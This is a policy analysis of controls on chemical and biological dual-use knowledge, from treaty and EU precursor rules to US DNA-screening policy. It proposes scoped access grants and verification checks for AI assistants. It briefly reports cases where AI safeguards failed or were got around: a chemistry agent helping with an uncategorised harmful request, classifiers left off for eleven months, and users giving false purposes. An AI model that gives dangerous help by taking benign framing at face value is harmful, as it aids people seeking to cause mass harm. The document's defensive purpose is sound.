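The criterion is less useful for detecting an individual attacker. It contains no figures, so someone has to judge how much of a chemical a given purpose requires, and small amounts are consistent with many purposes. Inspectors who compare a national industry's output with its needs may notice a military stockpile, but they would not notice one person with a few bottles. The Convention leaves such people to national police and courts. NACWC's *Introduction* describes each member state's duty to ensure that toxic chemicals and precursors within its borders are used only for permitted purposes.

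### Explosives precursors in the European Union

The European Union's rules on explosives precursors target individual buyers. These substances are used in homemade bombs rather than chemical weapons, but regulating them poses a similar problem because some are also in household and garden products.

The current law is *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019). According to guidelines from Fecc (2024), the European association of chemical distributors, it replaced an earlier regulation on February 1, 2021, because the threat from homemade explosives remained high and kept changing.

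The regulation sets a concentration limit for each restricted substance. Anyone may buy a product at or below the limit. Above it, members of the public may not buy, possess or use the product unless their country issues licences for it. Even licence holders may not exceed a second, higher limit. According to the regulation's preamble, private individuals have almost no legitimate need for anything stronger, because an alternative product or a weaker concentration would serve the same purpose.

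A limit on concentration is easier to apply than a limit on quantity, because the shop only has to read the label and no one has to add up how much a household has bought over the years.

Before issuing a licence, the authorities must consider whether the applicant needs the substance, whether a safer one would do, how the applicant will store it, and whether they have a criminal record. The licence is a form of verified context, since an official rather than the buyer confirms these facts. It lasts at most three years.

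Businesses can buy above the limits for their work, but the seller must ask for proof of identity, the buyer's trade and the intended use, and keep this information for 18 months. The seller can skip the check if it has verified the customer within the past year and the new order does not differ significantly from earlier ones.

Sellers must also report suspicious transactions. The regulation lists warning signs, such as a buyer who cannot plausibly explain what the product is for, wants an amount or combination unusual for private use, or refuses to show identification. *Restricted explosives precursors* (2020), the annex as it stood in UK law at the end of 2020, gives sellers 24 hours to report a suspicious transaction or a significant theft or disappearance. Reporting a customer requires much less certainty than refusing a sale, because the police can investigate and may have information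 that the seller lacks.

The regulation applies directly in every EU country, but governments have to set the penalties and name an office to receive the reports. Sellers who ignore the rules risk little where nobody enforces them. Novinata.bg's *Затягат контрола върху вещества за производство на експлозиви заради заплахата от тероризъм* describes a Bulgarian government bill that would set the penalties and name the office, more than five years after the regulation began to apply.

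### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A laboratory can order DNA by sending a supplier the sequence as a text file, and receive the molecules by post. Because a biologist can multiply a tiny sample, suppliers check the sequence and the customer rather than the quantity.

In the sequence check, software compares the order with sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. In the customer check, the supplier confirms the buyer's identity and, if the software flags the order, asks about the intended use. Both checks are necessary because a vaccine laboratory may have good reason to order a flagged sequence.

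For years, American suppliers of synthetic nucleic acids screened orders voluntarily. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) dates the official guidance to 2010, when the government presented screening as a best practice. In April 2024, a framework made screening a condition of federal life sciences funding, according to the *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* page from the US health department's preparedness office (ASPR). In May 2025, an executive order told agencies to revise or replace that framework, which left suppliers unsure what rules would follow.

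The replacement, known as NSTM-6, came on November 5, 2026, and is described in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security non-profit. Recipients of federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of a DNA or RNA chain), verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, will set the standards and test the screening software with simulated attacks.

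The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that print DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. The machine must not run any job that an approved screening program has not authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified. A check at purchase could not screen these jobs, because the buyer decides what to print after the machine arrives.

A researcher who violates the policy can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. But the policy takes full effect only in October 2027, and it does not bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier that serves only these customers has little reason to pay for screening. A future administration could revise the policy without Congress's approval.

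NTI wants Congress to extend screening to every supplier, and bipartisan bills are pending in both chambers. One proposal, from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, would require all companies that sell to US customers to screen orders, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA manufacturers have signed an open letter calling for such a law. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that helped organise the letter, describes it in *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

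Other governments are working on their own rules. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) discusses initiatives in the UK, the EU and New Zealand, and suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty because foreign suppliers want access to the US market. The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act with new biosecurity safeguards in December 2025. The proposal was still at an early stage in mid-2026 (Mondaq, *Bridging The Gap*).

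### When a list falls behind

A list of controlled substances or sequences always lags behind unlisted ones that could serve the same purpose.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's general purpose criterion, a harmful purpose is enough to make an unlisted chemical illegal. The treaty's schedules also cover whole families of chemicals as well as individual ones, and member states can amend them. Amendment is slow, however, and the first changes came in 2019, 22 years after the treaty took effect. The criterion also doesn't help officials detect unlisted chemicals, because a customs officer who checks a shipment against a list will not stop a chemical that is missing from it.

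European lawmakers have proposed new rules on drug precursors, the chemicals used to make illegal drugs. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes tougher chemical rules to combat drug precursors in online trade* reports that committees of the European Parliament want companies to report suspicious transactions in unlisted precursors too. Member countries could temporarily restrict a new substance that poses a serious or imminent threat, and the Commission would have three months to assess whether to restrict it across the EU. The draft would also ban "designer precursors", close relatives of controlled substances with no known legitimate use outside research and innovation. Member governments have since agreed their own negotiating position, according to The Brussels Times' *EU Council backs targeting drug precursors in sweeping crackdown*, but the rules are not yet law.

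For DNA, regulators have tried to define danger by function. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) describes a change to the earlier American standard, due in October 2026, that would have required suppliers to catch sequences with dangerous functions even if they resembled nothing on a list. Less than two weeks before the deadline, the government had not published the guidance it had promised on how to do this. NSTM-6 makes NIST responsible for maintaining both a list and an algorithm for identifying sequences of concern. Predicting what an unfamiliar sequence does is much harder than comparing it with known ones, so the success of this approach will depend heavily on how good NIST's tests are.

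### Why an answer is harder to control than a delivery

Controls on chemicals work partly because matter is easy to account for. An inspector can weigh a factory's stock and compare it with the factory's records:

unexplained amount = bought − used − lost as waste − still in stock

If a factory bought 10 tonnes of a precursor, used 9.2, lost 0.5 as waste and has 0.2 left, then 0.1 tonnes are missing. The inspector can ask the factory to explain the missing amount, which may be due to something innocent, such as a faulty scale.

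No one can do this calculation for an AI assistant's answer, because instructions, unlike precursors, aren't used up when a chemist makes a batch. The chemist can follow them again or send them to many other people. A government can seize chemicals or block the next delivery, but a developer that closes a user's account can't take back the answers the user already has.

Scale is also much harder to confirm for AI requests than for chemical sales, which complicates any attempt to limit requests by scale. A supplier knows how much it has shipped to a customer. An assistant has only the user's word that he wants to make ten grams of something, and much of its advice may apply equally well to a larger batch.

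An AI developer's record of a conversation can reveal what a user is trying to do, what has gone wrong and what he already understands, while a supplier's invoice shows little more than a product and an amount. But the conversation record covers only what the developer supplied and what the user chose to disclose, whereas police can use a delivery record to start looking for the goods.

Synthetic DNA falls somewhere between goods and information. A sequence is information, and many are publicly available, but a biologist needs the physical molecule for laboratory work. The American policy does not restrict published sequences and instead applies its check when a supplier or machine turns a sequence into DNA. No comparable check occurs when an AI assistant explains a procedure, because the developer supplies only the explanation and the physical step happens later, where the developer cannot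 see it.

Lawmakers can restrict information directly. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids member states to assist anyone "in any way" with a prohibited activity, which is broad enough to include advice. The Brussels Times' *EU targets firearms trafficking with tough penalties, rules on 3D printing* reports on a draft EU directive of February 2026 that would make it a crime to illicitly create, possess or share blueprints for 3D-printed guns. The maximum prison sentence would be at least two years, compared with at least eight for trafficking in or making illicit guns. Such a law can deter and punish, but it can't recover a file that people have already copied. A law is also easier to draft for gun blueprints, which have an obvious use, than for advice on purifying an industrial chemical.

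Rules that control goods can also reveal information. The Bulgarian bill would abolish special labels on products containing explosives precursors, because the labels might draw attention to products that people could misuse.

Controls on goods still apply after an AI safeguard fails. Someone who gets good instructions from an assistant may still need to buy a restricted precursor or order a flagged sequence, and a seller who checks may stop them. This barrier does not exist for ingredients that anyone can buy.

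## Limiting what may be asked by scale, duration and purpose

A developer cannot take back an answer, so any limit has to apply before the assistant responds. With request scopes, the developer records each user's limits in advance as a grant, and the system checks every new request against that grant.

### What a grant contains

A complete grant has six entries:

- Subject: the substances, organisms or processes the user may ask about.
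- Scale: the largest quantity, or the latest stage of production, for which the assistant will help.
- Duration: how long, or over how many linked requests, the assistant will support one project.
- Purpose: the work the answers are for.
- Detail: the deepest kind of help the user may have, from general facts up to procedures and troubleshooting.
- Expiry: the date on which the grant ends unless someone renews it.

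Duration and expiry are easy to confuse. A grant of access that expires after a year might cover several projects, each with a duration limit of two months.

Suppose a request concerns subject *s* at scale *q*, serves purpose *p*, calls for level of detail *d*, and would be the *n*th linked request in its project. If the capital letters stand for the limits in the user's grant, the assistant answers in full only if:

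s ∈ S, q ≤ Q, n ≤ N, p ∈ P, d ≤ D and today ≤ E

A request must meet every condition, and a wide margin on one does not make up for failing another. For example, permission to discuss tonnes of one substance does not allow a user to discuss a gram of a different one.

When a condition fails, the system has three options. It can answer only the part of the request the grant covers, for example by explaining why purity matters but not how to purify anything. It can ask for verification if the missing permission depends on a fact someone could confirm. Or it can refuse if no reasonable grant would cover the request. Wybitul proposes a similar range of responses for a system that sorts answers by subject and risk. A user without the right credential would see a message naming the one required. When the classifier was unsure, the system might let the model write the answer but log and review it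 before the user saw it.

To narrow an answer, the system has to set the permitted level of detail before the model starts writing. An assistant that starts a full answer and stops when it reaches something sensitive would often reveal useful chemistry about the forbidden target before refusing. *onepot-Bench 0* (2026), a set of chemistry tests for language models, classifies such responses as partial disclosure.

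Scopes are based on a principle from computer security called least privilege, which gives each person or program only the access its task requires. For example, a program that prints payslips needs to read salaries but not to change them. The principle limits the damage if a member of the payroll staff is dishonest or someone steals a password, and applying it does not require assuming that the staff are dishonest.

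Anthropic has applied least privilege to who gets access, but much less to what they can ask about. In November 2025, it began exempting employees of large organisations from its classifiers individually, based on demonstrable need, instead of exempting the whole organisation. One life sciences company may use up to 10,000 of these exemptions. But the real-time classifiers do not restrict the model's answers to exempt employees at all, so specialists in different vaccine strains have the same freedom. A request scope would limit what employees can ask as well as who has access.

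### Scale

Chemists usually develop a process in three stages. In bench work, they use small amounts in laboratory glassware to find out whether a reaction is useful. In pilot work, they use scaled-down plant equipment to find out what goes wrong in larger batches. Production is routine manufacture, often by the tonne.

Making a chemical in a plant requires partly different knowledge from making it on the bench. If an engineer doubles every dimension of a vessel, it holds eight times as much liquid but has only four times as much surface through which heat can escape. A reaction that stays cool on the bench may therefore overheat in a plant. Mixing, waste and worker safety also change with size, which is why companies employ process engineers as well as chemists.

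A developer can let an assistant explain a bench result but withhold the advice on equipment and operation that someone would need to manufacture the product. This limit works even if the user lies about the batch size, because it depends on what the answer contains. A limit based on the quantity the user mentions is much weaker, since anyone can type a smaller number.

There is some evidence that help with production matters. In Anthropic's chemistry trial with Mythos 5, participants devised attacks, but the model had no solution for producing at the scale those attacks required. If a later model had one, a scale limit would keep it from most users. An attacker restricted to small batches would have to make many of them, which takes time and requires repeated purchases that a supplier might notice.

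Much chemical knowledge is the same at every scale. Someone making a gram and someone making a tonne both need to know which substances react, which impurities cause trouble and how to recognise the product. A user with detailed bench instructions already has most of this knowledge, and can repeat a small batch instead of enlarging it. A scale limit therefore does little to restrict bench procedures, so the detail entry in the grant has to restrict them.

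A more serious problem is that some agents are dangerous in small amounts, as the gram-level treaty thresholds for the most tightly controlled chemicals reflect. In biology, the starting quantity is an even poorer guide to danger, because organisms multiply. A developer can use a scale limit to restrict help with production, but not every request below the limit is safe, so it has to exclude the most dangerous agents by subject, whatever the quantity. Scale limits are better suited to common industrial precursors, because causing great harm with those usually takes a lot of material.

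### Duration

The argument for limiting duration assumes that a novice would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. The same assumption guides Anthropic's work on jailbreaks. Anthropic made it in its May 2025 safeguards report and kept it in February 2026. The biological work takes months, so a non-expert would probably keep running into problems and coming back for help.

Anthropic accepts that a single session might be enough for an attacker. In that case, it expects its classifiers to remain useful, because they are meant to block both brief and prolonged help, but it would trust them less. It lists the length of access an attacker needs among the assumptions it monitors for change.

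The blogger thezvi, discussing the August edition of the risk report, agrees that sustained help is probably more dangerous than a single exchange. But he argues that a single exchange could still provide substantial uplift, because an attacker may be held back by only one or a few problems, which one good answer might solve. His argument applies best to people who already have most of the necessary skills. Anthropic's assumption is about non-experts, but it also warns that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced actors, who may need much less guidance.

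An invented calculation shows what a developer would gain from a duration limit. Suppose a novice's project needs 60 linked answers, and the grant allows 20 before someone at the company reviews the project. The novice has to pass a review after the 20th answer and another after the 40th. If each review independently has a 30% chance of exposing a dishonest project, then:

chance of passing both reviews: 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%

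So the reviews would stop about half of such projects. The true share is probably lower, because a cover story that convinces the first reviewer is likely to convince the second. An attacker who needs only 15 answers would not trigger a review at all.

Honest users go through the same reviews. If each review wrongly stops 5% of legitimate projects, about 10% of the legitimate projects that need 60 answers will be interrupted. Vaccine development and process engineering also take months, so a long project is not a sign of bad intent. A duration limit only makes users stop at intervals and explain their work, and its value depends on how well reviewers can judge the explanations.

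The limit would also have to be much higher than Anthropic's "dozens of queries" suggests. Novices in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues averaged 23 prompts a day. At that rate, a user would reach a limit of 60 on the third day. Most of those prompts were presumably routine, so a developer would have to count only requests that use sensitive knowledge and decide which of them belong to the same project. Users can also avoid the limit by spreading a project over several accounts.

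Counting requests works even less well when the assistant is an agent, which carries out a long task by itself after one instruction, because a single request might give the user the equivalent of dozens of answers. According to Anthropic, by February 2026 Opus 4.6 could do a wide range of tasks that would take a human specialist hours, though not with full reliability. The developer could instead limit the agent's work on a sensitive subject, such as the number of searches and calculations it performs, and pause it for a check when it reaches the limit. The drawback is that researchers who leave an agent running overnight could find that it stopped after an hour.

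A limit in days has a similar weakness. The crop-protection exercise with Mythos 5 suggested that an assistant can compress weeks of planning into a couple of days. But cell cultures would take just as long to grow, and requests for troubleshooting would still arrive at the pace of the laboratory work. A duration limit would therefore keep more of its value for troubleshooting than for planning.

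Anthropic's estimate is about biological work and may not hold for chemistry. A chemical project that took days instead of months would be over before a limit of several weeks had any effect. A developer would have to set the limit for precursors separately for each kind of process, and there is no published evidence on what those limits should be.

### Purpose

People who work with the same chemical often need different facts about it. A warehouse manager writing storage rules needs to know what the chemical must be kept away from and what to do about a spill. A paint maker needs to know how it affects drying and colour. Neither needs to know how to make it. If a user states a purpose, the assistant can leave out whatever that purpose does not require.

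Limiting an answer to the user's stated purpose is useful even when the statement is false. Someone who pretends to manage a warehouse gets advice on storing drums, which is of little help in making a weapon. The assistant doesn't have to decide whether to believe the user, because the claim only reduces what it will provide.

A dishonest user can claim whatever purpose requires the information he wants, such as developing a medicine or checking a supplier's process. A sensible rule is therefore to let an unconfirmed purpose narrow an answer but never widen it. Before giving more detail, the developer would need evidence from someone other than the user, such as an employer.

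Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes several users whose stated purposes were false. One was a self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau who used Claude to look for goods with both civilian and military uses. He claimed that the customer for one order of magnetic sensors would use them for civilian biomedical work. Anthropic concluded that he was probably buying for Russian government and defence customers, though it could not confirm this for every order. He also used Claude to write briefings for his director that described the purchases as a way round European trade controls.

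The case concerned conventional military goods, but someone buying precursors could do the same. Anthropic notes that this activity is hard to detect because each request, such as a supplier search or a price enquiry, looks mundane. A purpose limit would have made little difference to those requests, since a real biomedical buyer also needs quotes for sensors. The briefings were much stronger evidence of what he was doing than his stated purpose for the order.

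### Three users and one chemical

In an invented example of how the entries work together, a common industrial chemical is an ingredient in paint but could also be a starting material for something dangerous. A student, a coatings chemist and a plant engineer use the same assistant under different grants.

| Entry | Student | Coatings chemist | Plant engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | General chemistry | The chemical's behaviour in paint | One production line that uses the chemical |
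| Scale | No practical work | Bench | Production |
| Duration | No limit | Two months for each project | Two weeks for each fault |
| Purpose | Coursework | Improving a paint | Keeping the line running safely |
| Detail | General facts | Comparison and troubleshooting | Procedures and troubleshooting for that line |
| Expiry | None | Six months | One year |
| Who confirmed the facts | Nobody | Employer | Employer |

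Each of them asks two questions.

| User | Request | Decision | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | What does industry use the chemical for, and why do workers handle it carefully? | Answer in full | None |
| Student | How do factories purify it? | Narrow: explain why purity matters, without steps or conditions | The student has to find the rest in a library |
| Coatings chemist | Why did a paint turn cloudy after a change of supplier? | Answer in full | The time the original application took |
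| Coatings chemist | How should the mixture change for a pilot batch? | Ask the employer to confirm the pilot project | A delay of perhaps a day or two |
| Plant engineer | Why has the line's output fallen? | Answer in full | A dishonest engineer would get the same help |
| Plant engineer | How could someone make a little of a related compound that the plant does not use? | Refuse | An honest side project needs a new application |

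The engineer has permission for the largest quantities but the narrowest subject. The system refuses his second request, even though it involves a tiny amount, because it is unrelated to the production line. A system that ranked users from least to most trusted would probably have answered, because permission for production would have included everything below it.

A filter that blocked every question about the chemical would refuse all six requests, and an assistant with no restrictions would answer all six. Under the scopes, three requests get full answers, one gets a partial answer, one is delayed and one is refused. Honest users are clearly better off than under the filter, although each of them still loses something. If the cloudy paint takes more than two months to fix, the chemist also has to explain the overrun, even though product development often runs late.

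The developer in this example also has to know a lot, so someone has to write the grants, confirm the facts with two employers, and update the records when people change jobs. The student's second question has an ordinary textbook answer, so withholding it may not improve safety. To avoid such refusals, the developer could raise the level of detail the student is allowed on subjects that textbooks cover thoroughly.

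### What companies and researchers have built so far

OpenAI already limits some customers by purpose. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, an approved organisation may use the programme only for the activities described in its application. It must tell OpenAI if the information it gave changes, and report suspected misuse within 24 hours. OpenAI can ask for more documents at any time and can suspend access. The permitted activities can be very broad, from vaccine development to regulatory paperwork. The terms set no limit on quantity or project length. They are contractual, and do not describe any software that checks individual requests against the application.

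OpenAI also varies the depth of help. Its help page *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers of access to a family of models for biologists. Discovery is for everyday work, such as reviewing literature, interpreting protocols and planning experiments. Research is for work at the frontier of biology and includes a newer model. Each tier has its own safeguards, and an organisation with Discovery access needs a further review to move up. Both tiers cover only internal work by authorised staff, so a customer may not build the model into a product for outsiders. New users at an approved company don't get the model automatically, and OpenAI tells administrators to keep it off by default and turn it on for approved people. This is close to least privilege, although a tier covers a much wider range of requests than a single-project scope would.

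Most chemistry systems judge a request by the substance it names. ChemCrow, an agent that connects a language model to chemistry software, checks whether a request involves chemical weapons or explosives. *Controlling risks of AI in chemical science with agents* (2023) reports a case in which the agent ran both checks and then helped with a harmful request that belonged to neither category. A longer list would have caught that request, but it would not catch a request for an ordinary precursor that the user intended to misuse.

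The same paper introduced SciGuard, a gatekeeper between the user and a chemistry model. According to ScienceBlog's *AI Safety Net Blocks Toxic Chemical Recipes While Preserving Scientific Progress*, SciGuard interprets the user's intent, looks up substances in hazard databases and applies scientific guidelines and legal rules. It can account for a toxic chemical's lawful uses, such as making insecticide. Its developers report perfect safety scores on dangerous questions and 90% accuracy on legitimate tasks, but they wrote the test themselves, and SciGuard still has to infer intent from what the user tells it. Nothing in the article suggests that it considers the quantity requested or the length of the project.

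The tests researchers use to compare models have encouraged this focus on substances. In the part of *ChemSafetyBench* (2024) that deals with making chemicals, an AI judge extracts the substances named in the prompt and looks them up in PubChem, a public database. If any is dangerous, the judge counts the model's response as dangerous. One of the question templates asks only which safety precautions to take. A developer that tuned its assistant to score well on such a test would teach it to react to names, and would get no credit for teaching it to distinguish laboratory-scale from industrial-scale production.

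Newer tests also penalise excessive caution. *onepot-Bench 0* covers 282 target molecules, of which 50 are harmless and the rest range from banned sports drugs to chemical warfare agents. It rewards a model for helping with the harmless targets and refusing the others, and treats refusing everything and refusing nothing as opposite errors. *SafeMol* (2026) includes permitted requests about hazardous substances and counts separately how often a model refuses them for safety reasons. Wrong answers do not count as refusals, so poor chemistry alone cannot give a model a bad score on caution. A test of request scopes would also need to put the same question to a model under several different grants and check whether the answers differed as they should.

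The closest published proposal for limits on scale concerns laboratories that an AI system operates. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025), a review, recommends separating capability from permission, so that the language model can propose an experiment but separate controls determine whether the equipment carries it out. These controls include lists of permitted actions, restrictions on the chemical inventory, hardware limits and staged authorisation. In such a laboratory, the developer does not have to rely on the user's word about quantity, because the equipment has a fixed capacity and the stockroom records what it issues. None of these controls apply to a user who only reads the assistant's instructions and works elsewhere.

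No AI company or chemistry agent appears to have a publicly described system that limits a user's requests by quantity or project length, though some may have undisclosed ones. The table shows the progress made on each part of a request scope.

| Part of the scope | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Subject | In use, through filters and special access programmes |
| Purpose | In use, mainly through contracts |
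| Detail | Partly in use, through OpenAI's two tiers; proposed in finer steps by Wybitul |
| Scale | Proposed for automated laboratories; an inference for conversations |
| Duration | An inference from Anthropic's assumption about months of guidance |
| Expiry | An inference from least privilege and from licences for goods |
| One rule that combines all six | An inference, with no known working example |

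### Scopes compared with a blanket block

A blanket block refuses a whole subject to every general user, and Anthropic's filters on dual-use biology research come close to this. According to WDBO, the company uses them because it can no longer assure the public, as it could with its 2025 models, that the assistant is far from being able to help a sophisticated user with dangerous research.

The best argument for scopes is that a developer can introduce them without taking anything away from legitimate users. Wybitul points out that a company could require verification only for requests it would otherwise refuse. Users who skip verification would be no worse off than before, and those who complete it would get an answer. This would help the researchers whom current safeguards affect most. OpenAI acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards "can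 create high friction" for some people doing beneficial work.

Scopes also reduce the harm when an exemption is misused. Companies that block a subject still grant exemptions, and Anthropic expects to grant more over time. Someone who steals an account with a full exemption can ask about anything the classifiers would have blocked. Someone who steals the account of the coatings chemist in the example would get help only with bench-scale paint work, and only until the exemption expired.

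An expiry date would also expose some mistakes that would otherwise go unnoticed. The Next Web reported that an internal-use setting left Anthropic's contractor platforms without blocking classifiers for eleven months. If that setting had expired after 30 days, someone would have had to request it again and might have questioned why so many outsiders needed it.

Opponents of scoped access can draw the opposite lesson from the same incident. Every exception requires software that recognises it, and that software can fail. A system with thousands of grants therefore has many more settings to get wrong than one that refuses everybody. thezvi remarks that if someone claimed to have got past the classifiers, he would think there was a good chance they had gone round them instead of defeating them.

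More entries also mean more errors of judgement. A computer can check an expiry date exactly, but the system has to estimate a request's subject, scale, purpose and level of detail, and decide whether it belongs to an existing project. Suppose the system wrongly places a permitted request outside the grant 3% of the time on each of these five points, and the errors are independent. Then:

chance that a permitted request passes all five checks: 0.97⁵ ≈ 86%

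The system would refuse, delay or answer too narrowly about one permitted request in seven. That would be a great improvement for a chemist who now faces a blanket block, but a nuisance for one who already has a full exemption, and the employer might reasonably ask to keep that exemption. A harmful request that falls outside the grant on only one point would get through whenever the system misjudged that point.

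Some subjects may not divide neatly enough for scopes to work. Wybitul suggests breaking dangerous work into components, such as obtaining, growing and purifying a pathogen, and grading each component by how often it is used for harmless purposes. He cites the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of precursors as evidence that experts can do this for chemistry. But he concedes that some harmful projects may consist entirely of components that harmless work also needs. A scope wide enough to allow the harmless work would then allow the harmful project too, and only a block or a reliable check on the user would stop the harmful project.

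Requiring verification for requests that assistants now answer freely is harder to justify, because every legitimate user would lose unrestricted access. Wybitul estimates that a crude rule covering all questions about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries, and considers that acceptable. However, the burden would fall mostly on biologists, and the figure does not apply to chemistry. Cleaners, farmers, decorators and parents also ask about common chemicals, and few of them would apply for permission before asking about a household product.

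The choice between the two approaches therefore depends on the subject. For pathogens that could cause a pandemic, one wrong answer might do so much harm that a blanket block with a few closely supervised exceptions is easier to defend than thousands of narrowly defined grants. For industrial precursors, there are far more lawful users, the worst plausible harm is smaller, and limits on scale and detail match differences in what people need to know. A developer could start there by offering scopes only for chemistry requests that its filters already block. It could then compare refusals and misuse under the scopes with those under the block before restricting anything users can ask today.

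## Checking who is asking and why

A request scope is only as reliable as the facts it is based on. The coatings chemist in the example gets detailed help because an employer has confirmed the chemist's job, and a claim typed into the chat would not have been enough.

### Why a user's own explanation settles so little

Benign framing means presenting a sensitive request as part of harmless work, whether or not that is true. A toxicologist may say truthfully that she is writing a safety assessment, but someone who wants to poison people can make the same claim.

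Wybitul points out that making a model harder to trick into breaking its rules does not solve this problem. The model can follow its rules perfectly and still help the wrong person if that person has a convincing cover story.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, shows how much a piece of evidence should change the developer's view of a user:

odds of harmful intent after the evidence = odds before × (share of harmful users who offer the evidence ÷ share of honest users who offer it)

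Suppose one in 10,000 people who ask a certain question means harm. If harmful and honest users are equally likely to add a reassuring explanation, the fraction in brackets is 1 and the odds do not change. The fraction may be above 1, because honest users often see no need to explain. Now suppose the developer requires a certificate that 80% of honest users can produce but only 2% of harmful ones can. The fraction is 0.02 ÷ 0.8, or 0.025, and the odds that a user with a certificate means harm fall to about one in 400,000. The requirement also shuts out a fifth of honest users. These numbers are invented, but any real check also lowers the odds of harm and excludes some honest users.

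Developers should refuse users who state a harmful purpose. Anthropic regards such openness as a sign that the person is not very sophisticated, so a system that relies on stated intent will mostly catch careless attackers. It may also block honest researchers who have to write about toxicity and infection in alarming terms.

Verified context is information that someone other than the user has confirmed. An identity document shows who a person is and makes that person traceable. An employer can confirm a job, and a biosafety certificate shows that an authority trusts the holder with dangerous organisms. Each of these is harder to fake than a claim in a chat, though none shows what the person will do with an answer.

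### Wybitul's access controls

Wybitul (2025) proposes requiring this kind of evidence for access to particular kinds of knowledge. The developer would work with outside experts to sort sensitive material into categories by subject and risk, then choose a credential for each category. For pathogen biology, he would require proof of identity for moderate-risk material and a biosafety certificate for high-risk material. The system would refuse uncertain requests by default and answer them once the user has the right credential.

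For moderate risks, he suggests commercial identity checks or ORCID, a registry that gives researchers a permanent identification number. These one-time checks cost less than $2 per user. He expects them mainly to deter misuse and to leave a record for investigators after an incident. They would do little to show why someone wants access, and because anyone can register with ORCID, a number alone does not show that its holder is a scientist. For high risks, he would rely on existing certificates, such as government approval to handle dangerous pathogens.

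The system sorts the model's answers rather than the user's questions, and Wybitul considers three ways of doing this. One is to train a separate model for each level of access, which would keep the knowledge from anyone without that access but might require dozens of models. Another is to adapt the classifiers that already screen answers, although a small, fast classifier may miss something that the larger model can interpret.

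Wybitul's third option stores each sensitive subject in its own module, much like the removable modules that Roland and colleagues later tested. When the model starts to use its virology module, a separate program detects this and checks the company's records for the user's permission. If the user doesn't have it, the program stops the answer. A user who avoided the check by keeping the module inactive would also lose the knowledge inside it. Wybitul describes this design as entirely theoretical, and Roland and colleagues did not show that a module's activity can reliably trigger a check on the user.

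Besides refusing to answer or holding the answer for review, Wybitul suggests answering with a version of the model steered away from sensitive material, and tightening the limits on people who repeatedly try to get around them.

### How many requests a check would affect

Wybitul estimates that a crude rule covering every question about pathogens would affect 0.85% of queries. The estimate comes from the second version of the Anthropic Economic Index, a dataset of one million anonymised conversations from the free and Pro versions of Claude's consumer app. The dataset groups conversations by topic and gives each topic's share of the total.

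He took the narrowest topics and kept those whose descriptions contained word fragments such as "virus", "bacteria", "infect", "immune" or "neuro". He then dropped any that also contained fragments such as "nutri" or "agric", which suggested a false match. The remaining topics made up the 0.85%. A similar search for all of biology gave 2.98%.

The estimate could be too high or too low. Fragments such as "neuro" match a lot of biology unrelated to pathogens, but a question about a virus would be missed if it was filed under a general topic such as homework. The data also leaves out companies that reach Claude through their own software, which probably include drug developers.

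A small share of requests can still involve a large share of users. Suppose each person sends 200 requests a year and pathogen questions are spread evenly among everyone:

chance that a user asks at least one: 1 − 0.9915²⁰⁰ ≈ 82%

The true share would be lower, because biologists ask far more of these questions than other people do. But many parents ask about a child's infection at some point, and under the crude rule each would have to show identification or go without an answer. More people would therefore notice the rule than the 0.85% suggests, though that figure may overstate the inconvenience to biologists, who would verify once and then ask freely.

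### The programmes that exist

Anthropic vets customers by hand before exempting them from its real-time classifiers. A few hundred users were exempt in February 2026, besides those at the life sciences company with up to 10,000 exemptions. Anthropic now exempts a large organisation's employees one by one, but it still reviews the organisation's security as a whole. In November 2025 it also began to consider whether an applicant's activities, or its plans for Claude, could substantially raise the risk of harm.

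Anthropic in effect relies on the US government's vetting instead of its own for users of Claude Gov, a version that runs on isolated networks for Secret and Top Secret work. These users need a security clearance and must connect from approved locations. Anthropic does not require classifiers there and will serve as many authorised users as it has capacity for, although it notes that millions of people hold such clearances.

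Anthropic is also opening more formal routes. People can apply for adjusted safeguards through the Life Sciences Verification Program mentioned in its usage rules. Under the same rules, Anthropic can limit, suspend or end access if it suspects a violation, but hitting a block is not in itself evidence of one. Its programme with the US government covers the advanced biology abilities of Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic said in *Made with Fable 5.1* that enrolment for scientists would open soon.

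OpenAI has published more of its conditions for Trusted Access for Biology Research, which covers its mainline models. Applicants must prove their identity, their affiliation and their authority to apply, and the research must fit their institution's mission. The last condition is the closest the programme comes to checking purpose. A hospital that wants help with vaccine research meets it easily, whereas a haulage company would have to explain how such research fits its mission.

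OpenAI also expects the institution to have channels for reporting misconduct, regular reviews of who has access, background checks where appropriate, and a named person who watches for insider threats. False information on the form is a breach of contract, and OpenAI can end access without a refund.

Another programme lets models give select institutions more detailed answers on dual-use subjects. OpenAI still monitors these users and blocks answers associated with making weapons. This is safer than removing the real-time classifiers altogether, because some protection remains if the vetting fails. But it requires a classifier that can tell advanced research from weapons work, the distinction developers find hardest to draw.

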